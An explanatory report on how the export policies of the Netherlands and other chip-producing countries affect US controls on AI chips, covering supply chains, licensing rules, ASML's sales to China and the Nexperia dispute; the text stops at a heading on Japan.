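# How the Policies of Other Chip-Producing Countries Affect AI Chip Export Controls

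## How AI chips are made and how export controls reach them

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

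American companies design most of the world's AI chips but manufacture few of them. The chips are made mainly in Taiwan, using Dutch, Japanese and American machines and memory largely from South Korea. Each country's government decides what may leave its territory, so a US control can work at one step of production and fail at the next. China also has its own foundries and equipment makers.

### From design to data centre

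Nvidia's H200 is a useful example because US rules now mention it by name. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Engineers design chips with specialised software, and three US-based companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's subsidiary Mentor Graphics) hold about 70 per cent of the market for that software, according to the industry survey *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). The ten largest chip designers without factories earned 359 billion dollars in 2025. US companies earned 330 billion of that, including 206 billion by Nvidia. This ranking covers every type of chip and excludes smaller designers. Across the whole design industry, the US share in 2024 was about 69 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Taiwan and 12 per cent for China.

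The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the H200 this is TSMC, in Taiwan. The foundry builds up the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. It deposits a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, etches away the unprotected parts and implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts. It repeats these steps, with variations, many times. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps, with as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. The lack of one input can stop production far downstream.

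Lithography, the step that projects the pattern, determines how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest. The leading AI chips need EUV, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines. The tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection come chiefly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japan matters even more in materials, where four Japanese companies supply roughly three-quarters of high-end photoresists and nearly all EUV photoresists.

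Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it doesn't have to wait for data. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the processor and memory stacks lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than ordinary packaging.

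Epoch AI, a research group, also estimated that packaging was the step that most limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the main limit during 2025. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Logic wafers limited production less, because the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. These shortages matter for export controls because a supplier with no spare output can sell to China only by selling less to other customers.

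The last steps are the hardest to trace. Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards and install the boards in server racks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), this work takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. No single country dominates assembly as Taiwan dominates fabrication.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the supply chain is, which is also useful for the step-by-step shares below.

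| Step | Leading country | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | About 92% of revenue of the ten largest designers without factories, 2025 | Calculated from *Taiwan at the Core* |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100% (ASML) | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | United States | 43.7% of revenue of the ten largest suppliers, third quarter of 2025; Netherlands 27.7%, Japan 24.1%, China 4.4% | *Taiwan at the Core* |
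| High-end photoresists | Japan | Roughly 75% | *Taiwan at the Core* |
| Foundry production | Taiwan | 72.3% (TSMC alone), first quarter of 2026; China's largest foundry, SMIC, 5.1% | *Taiwan at the Core* |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 57% for the largest supplier; three companies hold the whole market | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Taiwan | About 90% (TSMC) | Akimitsu |

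The foundry figure understates Taiwan's position in AI chips because it includes many older and simpler chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 per cent, though that figure comes from 2021 research.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that they depend on one or very few suppliers that nobody can soon replace. Akimitsu's argument about why they matter starts from an input's share of the chip's cost. If that share is θ, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the chip's cost by θ per cent. For an input like gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone, θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise has little effect on the chip's cost. The danger is losing the supply, because the chip cannot be made without gallium at any price. HBM is a partial exception, because a price rise can also hurt buyers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM had reached about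 two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, so a 10 per cent rise in its price adds nearly 7 per cent to that cost.

### What a control can attach to

US export controls can apply to the goods, the buyer, the purpose or the help that an American gives. Allen and Goldston (2025) group the rules into these four kinds in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

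A list-based control applies to goods, software or technology that match a written description. The entries on BIS's Commerce Control List set technical limits, and an exporter whose product exceeds them may need a licence, depending on the destination. The H200 is on the list because of its computing power.

An end-user control restricts exports to a particular customer. BIS's main instrument for this is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. The list includes the Chinese companies Huawei, YMTC, which makes memory chips, and Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment.

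An end-use control restricts goods according to their intended use, so it can cover goods that are on no control list. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for items that would help to produce advanced chips in China, which it defined at the time as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below and storage chips with 128 layers or more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from November 2026 under which a data centre outside China needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule is aimed at remote access, which is the use of computing power over a network without possession of the chips.

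A services control covers what people do. American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, so an American engineer needs one to repair a machine used for that production, even if the machine contains nothing American.

When an export needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant it under the review policy for that control. The policy can be as strict as a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban, or as loose as case-by-case review. A government can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the control list.

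### Measuring a chip's computing power

The main measure on the list for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on). The formula includes bit length because a processor can usually double its speed by working on numbers half as long, so speed alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful in one mode as in another.

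Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut for data that contain many zeros. Hence

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

On 8-bit numbers the speed is about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800.

Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to subject a data-centre chip to export controls, and the H200 has more than three times that. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second threshold at 21,000. Chips below it, with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China, subject to a number of conditions. BIS gave the H200 as an example. It still needs a licence but now has a better chance of getting one.

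### Reaching goods made abroad

US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan because two rules extend US jurisdiction beyond the US border. The foreign direct product rule depends on whether what was used to produce the item has a connection to the United States, and the de minimis rule depends on the item's US content.

US export controls can apply when a Chinese company designs its own AI processor and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, even if no American company is a party to the deal and the chip never passes through the United States. They can apply because the foundry's production line includes American machines. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product. A major component is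 any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one such machine is enough. The foundry needs a US licence if the processor's performance puts it on the control list and the foundry knows that it is going to China.

There are several versions of the rule. The version for advanced computing depends on the item's performance, and it also applies when the buyer is in another country but has its headquarters in China. Another version, for certain companies on the Entity List, does not depend on performance, so it can cover ordinary chips if US technology helped to make them. Both versions depend heavily on what the seller knows about the destination. That leaves room for diversion, in which controlled goods reach a forbidden user after an apparently lawful export.

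The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made product under US jurisdiction when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 per cent. If a Japanese company sells a machine there for 10 million dollars, the rule covers the machine if it contains 3 million dollars' worth of such parts, but not if it contains 2 million. A manufacturer can respond by designing American parts out.

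In December 2024, alongside BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the threshold fell to zero for specified chipmaking equipment, so a machine containing any US-origin circuitry is subject to US rules. BIS counts a chip as US-origin if American machines helped to make it, which Allen and Goldston read as covering practically every chip in the world. On paper, then, US rules cover nearly all modern chipmaking equipment. But BIS exempted exports from a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, which suggests there were limits to how far Washington would push its closest partners at the time.

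The effect of a legal claim over a foreign factory also depends on enforcement. BIS can threaten to cut off a foreign company's American supplies, but it has no police powers in Taiwan or the Netherlands, and it needs local customs officers and records to find out what left either country. The Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which favours tougher controls, concedes that enforcement of the foreign direct product rule stayed limited without coordination with allies.

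### The rules of October 2022

The controls of 7 October 2022 combined nearly all of these instruments. They restricted the sale of high-end AI chips to any customer in China, whether military or civilian. They also added chipmaking equipment to the list, introduced the end-use control on advanced chip production, stopped Americans from supporting such production without a licence, and extended the foreign direct product rule. According to Allen and Goldston, the controls reversed nearly thirty years of US trade policy.

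The United States acted alone at first, partly because it could not use the established process for agreeing on controls with other countries. Most allied export control systems grew out of agreements against the spread of weapons, and the one that covers goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia, and all of them must consent to any change to its list. Members can usually add items only once a year, and the CSIS report estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in good conditions. Russia has vetoed updates since 2022. The October controls also targeted a particular state, which Wassenaar's founding document does not allow.

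Members can still go beyond the common list on their own, and the United States chose to act first and persuade the others afterwards. A US official acknowledged the risk at the time, telling Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict some equipment.

The first version of the controls had a gap that allies did not cause. Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and BIS later judged that these were nearly as capable for training AI models. BIS closed the gap in October 2023. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had access to one of these chips, the H800, which it used to train its R1 model.

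### What it means for a control to work

People who argue about whether chip controls work are often judging them by different measures, and a control can do well on one and badly on another.

Supply denied is how many more chips or machines China would have obtained without the control. Nobody observes what China would have obtained, so every estimate depends on a guess. Stockpiles further complicate the estimates because a ban on new sales does not affect chips already in the country. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly trained an earlier model on Nvidia A100 chips that it had bought before October 2022.

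Time gained is how much later China reaches a given level of capability. Calculating it from the supply denied requires a growth rate. If China's supply doubles every year, and a control cuts it to a fraction k of what it would have been while growth continues at the same pace, the delay is log₂(1/k) years. A cut to 0.6 delays China by about nine months, and a cut to 0.9 by less than two. In a fast-growing industry, even a large cut in supply causes only a modest delay unless the control also slows growth. The control could instead speed up growth by giving Chinese companies a protected home market to invest in.

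The cost of export controls includes lost sales, the research those sales would have funded, and retaliation. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, stresses that allied economies bear an uneven share of this cost, and argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset that share if it wants them to keep participating. Some in Tokyo worried about this in 2023 because Japanese equipment makers rely heavily on Chinese customers.

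### The arithmetic of backfilling

Backfilling means that foreign suppliers make the sales that a control has forbidden to domestic ones. Its effect on supply denied is easy to work out. Let US companies hold a share u of China's purchases of some product. A US ban removes u and leaves 1 − u. If other suppliers replace a fraction b of the lost sales, China gets bu back, and keeps

1 − u + bu = 1 − u(1 − b).

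With u = 0.4 and b = 0.75, China keeps 90% of its supply, but if b drops to 0, it keeps 60%. The same American rule denies China four times as much in the second case, and the difference comes entirely from suppliers the rule does not bind.

American companies lose all of their sales in both cases, which is 0.4 of the market. When b = 0.75, they lose four dollars of sales for every dollar's worth of goods that China goes without. In general the ratio is 1/(1 − b), which rises quickly as b approaches 1. American equipment makers would therefore rather have their foreign competitors under the same rules than left unrestricted. BIS's regulations make some allowance for this problem. Under the end-use control on chip production, as reprinted in BIS's January 2026 rule, one ground for case-by-case review is that a foreign-made item not subject to the licence requirement "performs the same function".

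Alignment occurs when another state adopts controls with the same practical effect, and it changes both terms of the formula. Suppose that American companies supply 0.4 of a Chinese market, allied companies 0.5 and Chinese companies 0.1. If the allies join the ban, the forbidden share rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and only Chinese suppliers are left to backfill. If they can replace a tenth of the lost supply, China keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 of its original supply.

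The formula is simplified in that it treats a replacement as equal to the original, while a Chinese etching machine may work more slowly or spoil more wafers. The value of b also changes over time. It can be low in the first year, when rival suppliers have full order books, and much higher five years later, after they have built new factories. For HBM, b is probably near the low end in 2026 because every supplier is sold out.

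A single Dutch company sells all EUV machines, so China's supply depends on whether the Dutch government licenses their export. No American company sells these machines, so u = 0, and a ban that binds only American companies leaves China with 1 − 0 = 1, its entire supply. A Dutch ban has u = 1 and b = 0, which leaves China with none.

The United States can try to take over that decision by claiming jurisdiction over products that use American parts or technology. It still needs the other government to cooperate, or at least not to obstruct, and a government that sees the claim as an intrusion can greatly slow enforcement. More often the United States bargains, and so does China. The CSIS report records repeated threats by Chinese officials against countries that were considering joining the US controls. A government that holds a chokepoint has to expect pressure from both sides, and agreeing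 to a US request can expose it to quite different risks from those the United States faces.

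## The Netherlands: lithography machines and the Nexperia dispute

Both the United States and China have put pressure on the Dutch government. Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly pressed it to limit what ASML may sell to China, one of the company's largest markets. In 2025 China blocked exports of products from Nexperia, another Dutch chip company, and European carmakers warned that they would have to close factories.

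### EUV machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy US pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The government could do this under existing law. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, and each member decides for itself whether to license a listed item. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Members calculate the smallest printable feature as

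0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. For ASML's standard EUV machines this gives 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33, or about 14 nanometres. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Engineers call this immersion lithography. The formula then gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the list doesn't cover immersion machines. The weakness of the formula, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, is that it ignores multiple patterning, in which a foundry exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns.

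*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the EUV ban has held. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML answered that such a machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could move one unnoticed or run it without the company's knowledge. This is a good argument about a whole machine, but US officials also alleged anonymously that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, and parts are much easier to move. ASML denies that too, and nobody has published evidence for either accusation.

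### The understanding of January 2023

After October 2022, the United States needed Dutch and Japanese help with more than lithography. BIS had restricted 11 types of advanced equipment for which no foreign substitute existed. Dutch and Japanese companies had the skills to develop substitutes, but little reason to spend billions on them while American companies dominated the market. The US ban gave them a reason by leaving Chinese customers without an American supplier. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but could recover "in as little as a year or two" with Dutch or Japanese help. In the backfilling formula, b was low in 2022 and could have risen quickly.

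In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding" because some details were still unsettled. The governments published no text, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed two parts of it. The Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and they would stop their companies from making the sales that American companies had lost.

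CSIS's best guess was that the lithography restrictions would cover EUV and immersion machines but leave out older types. The US controls targeted logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, and a US national commission on AI had concluded in 2021 that limiting China's production of such chips required restricting both EUV and immersion machines. China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was also marketing "dry" DUV machines, which work without water. These were far inferior to ASML's, but the company had no immersion machine to sell.

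### Licences for DUV machines

On 30 June 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, published an order that required licences from 1 September to export some lithography machines and some advanced deposition equipment. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identified the lithography machines as the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. ASML had expected that parliament would need to pass a law, but the government introduced the requirement by ministerial order.

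Schreinemacher gave national security as the reason. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called the step "country-neutral" and did not mention China or the United States. DutchNews.nl's *ASML facing stricter controls on exports to China from September* (2023) described the same rules as the outcome of negotiations with Washington about China. Despite the neutral wording, officials can still treat countries differently when they decide on licences.

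ASML's immersion machines all use the same wavelength and nearly the same aperture, so the Wassenaar formula can't distinguish newer machines from older ones. The Dutch order instead used overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with another, and covered machines with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning, because a small misalignment between exposures can ruin the chip.

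Chinese buyers had plenty of time to prepare, because seven months passed between the January understanding and the start of licensing, and the Dutch government then granted licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted models to China until the end of 2023. According to TMTPost's *ASML* (2023), the company expected to get essentially no such licences from January 2024. Shortly before that date, the government partly revoked a licence for two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Bloomberg reported at the time that US officials had asked for some of these shipments to stop.

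In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to older machines. BIS claimed jurisdiction, on the basis of their American content, over immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. This covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch order had not restricted. ASML now needed US permission to ship them from the Netherlands to those factories.

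The Dutch government ended this arrangement by adopting the control itself. Since 7 September 2024 it has required its own licence for the 1970i and 1980i, and under BIS's rules the Dutch requirement replaces the American one. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this "a technical change" with no expected effect on the company's finances. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, again cited security, and China's commerce ministry criticised the decision. Matching the US control gave the Netherlands back the licensing decision, which was a reason to align even if it doubted the American case for restricting the older machines.

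The Dutch requirement applies to every destination outside the European Union, whereas the US rule had applied to a limited number of advanced factories in China. But the Dutch government decides case by case and stresses that the measure is not a ban. As CSIS noted in 2023, it does not have to announce a stricter review policy, so outsiders cannot tell from the published rules how many machines it allows to be exported.

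A further extension of the Dutch controls took effect on 1 April 2025, adding specific measuring and inspection equipment. The government's announcement, *Klever* (2025), described the number of goods involved as very limited. It did not mention the new US controls of December 2024, but sources told Bloomberg that the Dutch measures closely followed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

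The European Union made a broader promise in its August 2025 joint trade statement with the United States. It said it planned to work with Washington on technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States", so that technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". Just before this, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, and the US undertook to try to make those exports easier once the requirements were in place. The promise therefore seems mainly about keeping American chips from being diverted through Europe. It is also a statement of intent. EU-wide export controls generally need the consent of every member state, and the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences.

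### What China bought

ASML's sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the controls were getting stricter.

| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | about €8 billion, machines only | about 33% of machine sales |
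| 2026 (company forecast) | €43–45 billion | about €8.6–9.0 billion | about 20% |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports, and the total for 2025 comes from its *Strategic report*. The last row multiplies ASML's forecast for total sales by the 20 per cent share that ASML (2026) gave in July.

Some of the jump in 2023 was surely stockpiling, since Chinese companies knew that the licence requirement was coming. ASML's explanation is that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and was working through a backlog of orders, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. The yearly totals don't show how much each contributed, and both would produce a rise that fades once customers have their machines.

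The rise in ASML's sales to China has faded less than the company expected. In October 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that sales to China in 2026 would fall well below 2024 and 2025 levels (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). At the start of 2026 the company forecast total sales of 34 to 39 billion euros, with 20 per cent, or 6.8 to 7.8 billion, coming from China. By July it had raised the total and kept China's share at 20 per cent, so expected sales to China rose by more than a billion euros. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

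China is spending about three times as much on ASML's products as before the Dutch licence requirement. The controls have changed which machines it can buy, so spending is a poor measure of how much capability it has lost. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Some of these were probably dry machines, which need no Dutch licence.

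### Advanced chips without EUV

On 29 August 2023, three days before the Dutch order took effect, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The phone's processor showed that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, could make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines and without EUV. According to IO+, the same approach now lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips.

This method was already in use outside China. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2018, also used only DUV machines. The foundry splits a pattern that is too dense for one exposure into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, often with extra deposition and etching in between. The difficulty is the amount of added work. In the mid-2010s ASML estimated that a 7-nanometre chip would need 34 critical exposures with immersion DUV machines alone, compared with 9 using EUV.

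A machine that has to expose every wafer 34 times finishes far fewer wafers a day. Extra exposures also give each chip more chances to fail. If each exposure leaves a fraction p of the chips intact, and failures are independent, the yield after n exposures is pⁿ. With a made-up value of p = 0.985, the yield is 0.985⁹ ≈ 0.87 after 9 exposures and 0.985³⁴ ≈ 0.60 after 34. Dividing yield by the number of exposures gives 0.87 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.097 and 0.60 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.018, so the 9-exposure process produces more than five times as many good chips per exposure. The comparison leaves out the much higher price of an EUV machine, but it shows how the effects of lost machine time and lower yield multiply.

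Chinese yields have been lower than this. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Multiple patterning can't be the only reason, because TSMC got good yields from its DUV process. SMIC had less experience than TSMC and restricted access to other American equipment, and its yields can improve as it learns. But it will still need the extra exposures, and each finer generation of chips requires more of them.

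A foundry without EUV needs many more immersion machines for the same output. This is why the US government cares about older models such as the NXT:1980i, even though no single one matches an EUV machine.

### Servicing the installed machines

According to IO+, more than 300 of the DUV machines that China has bought are thought to be running in its factories. A ban on new sales does not affect these machines, but ASML supplies them with spare parts, maintenance and software updates. In 2021, the US commission on AI wrote that export limits should reduce the ability of Chinese companies "to repair or replace existing equipment".

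Servicing can also increase a machine's output. In ASML's July interview, Dassen described strong worldwide demand for upgrades, many of them software that raises productivity almost immediately. If upgrades made 300 machines 10 per cent faster, the gain would equal 30 new machines, without any machine being exported. The interview included no separate figure for upgrades in China.

American citizens already need a US licence to support advanced chip production in China, but that rule does not apply to ASML's Dutch or Chinese engineers. ASML earns an estimated 1 to 1.5 billion dollars a year from servicing machines in China, much less than from selling them there, so the Dutch government might see a servicing ban as less costly than a sales ban. But it would mean abandoning customers who bought their machines legally, and China has adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could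 face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

Nobody knows how quickly output would fall without ASML's help. Critics of a servicing ban told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy the machines they already have. The companies could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. The effect of a ban would probably start small and grow as parts wore out, which would give Chinese engineers time to find replacements.

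### Would wider limits speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that a US bill to force allies into tighter controls would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). The Dutch government also opposes the bill, and its trade minister said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

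In the same week, Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and lacked motivation (Caixin, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*, 2026). His claim is compatible with Dassen's, despite the apparent conflict. As long as Chinese foundries can buy ASML's machines, they have little reason to buy worse domestic ones, so domestic makers don't get the orders and factory experience that would help them improve.

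John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, thinks ASML will lose the Chinese market whether or not exports are restricted. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out. On this view, selling more machines only makes China stronger in the meantime.

A ban on ASML's sales of immersion machines to China can speed up Chinese toolmaking and still leave China with fewer machines overall. Suppose Chinese companies would have a competitive immersion machine in ten years if ASML kept selling, and in six if it stopped. Under the ban, China would get no new immersion machines for six years. It would have its own for the next four, but without the ban it would have had ASML's during those years anyway.

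The ban would leave China better off only if Chinese companies made more advanced lithography machines than the Netherlands now allows to be exported to China. That is possible, because a company that succeeded with an older model would have money and experience to develop the next one. Chinese companies could also start selling abroad and take customers from ASML, which would then have less to spend on research.

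ASML's case is stronger on leverage. In the example, the Dutch government can keep threatening a cutoff for ten years if sales continue, but it has no leverage left after six if it cuts China off now. How useful the extra four years are depends on whether the government would ever carry out the threat.

The record on EUV gives some support to both sides. China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, which gave it a strong reason to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips, so after more than six years China still had no EUV machine it could use in production. Immersion machines are considerably simpler, so a ban on those would probably delay China less.

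### The Nexperia dispute

China has mostly responded to the ASML controls with criticism. It acted much more forcefully in 2025 over Nexperia, a company in Nijmegen that grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for products such as car airbags, lighting and power systems. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020.

The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The restrictions did not cover its subsidiary Nexperia until September 2025, when the affiliates rule extended them to companies at least half owned by a listed one. At the end of that month, the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War emergency law, and took control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. It cited problems with the company's governance and risks to Europe's chip supply.

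In October, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, and placed nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent administration. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) attributes the suspension to the government, but the more detailed timeline in *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (Yicai Global, 2026) attributes it to the court. The difference mattered later because a minister can withdraw his own order but not a court's.

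The Dutch government denied acting because of US pressure. Court documents that Tan cites show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the US restrictions if it removed Zhang. US policy was therefore at least part of the background, though the government may also have had its own worries about the company.

China responded in early October by forbidding Nexperia and its subcontractors to export components from China. It also told the company's Chinese employees to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters. Over 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so the export ban stopped most of the Dutch company's supply. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might soon have to close. Carmakers could not simply buy similar chips elsewhere, because replacements must first meet strict reliability standards.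 Like the gallium in an AI chip, Nexperia's chips cost very little but are needed to finish the product.

The crisis eased after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, under which the United States put off the affiliates rule for a year. On 1 November China announced that it would loosen the export ban. The Dutch government suspended its order later that month, according to Yicai Global. Tan describes the reversal as a gesture of goodwill but dates it to January 2026. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January.

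The effect of Chinese pressure on the Dutch government's decision to suspend the order is hard to separate from the effect of the truce. The threat to car factories must have weighed on the decision, but by then China had begun to loosen its ban and the United States had put off the rule that helped to start the dispute.

The Nexperia case shows that China can impose large costs on a chip-producing country within weeks, using a product unrelated to the technology in dispute. Much of that cost fell on carmakers in Germany and Sweden, which had no say in the Dutch decision. The case also shows that a US rule can cause trouble for an ally. Dutch officials had advance notice of the affiliates rule, but Tan argues that the US presented it more as a demand to remove Zhang than as an attempt to coordinate.

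The Nexperia dispute offers much less evidence about AI chips. China was defending a Chinese owner's control of a company, and there is no public evidence that it demanded or received any concession on ASML. The Dutch licence requirements for lithography machines stayed in force, and Nexperia's products do not limit how many AI processors China can make. The dispute may well have made the Dutch government more reluctant to agree to the next US request, but ASML's sales are also a simpler explanation for the Dutch objections to tighter controls in 2026.

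Tan expects reluctance to grow if allies continue to suffer the consequences of decisions they did not help make. He cites the US decision to allow H200 sales to China, since making that chip requires the EUV machines that the Netherlands has refused to sell there. He proposes that the United States and its allies threaten joint restrictions whenever China punishes one of them. Washington would have found that promise hard to keep in October 2025, when it was negotiating its own truce with Beijing.

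Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia after the government's retreat, because the court's measures remained in place. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. The Chinese court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with shares in their Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia filed its own $2 billion suit in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese units had built a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies the allegations.

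In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw claims from the Chinese court, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

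Wingtech has lost heavily in the dispute. Its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares have lost more than 70 per cent of their value this year. It plans to appeal against the November ruling, which it says has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). If Chinese courts agree, the Dutch court can penalise Wingtech in Europe but has little power over the Chinese plants that package most of Nexperia's chips.

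## Japan: chipmaking equipment and materials

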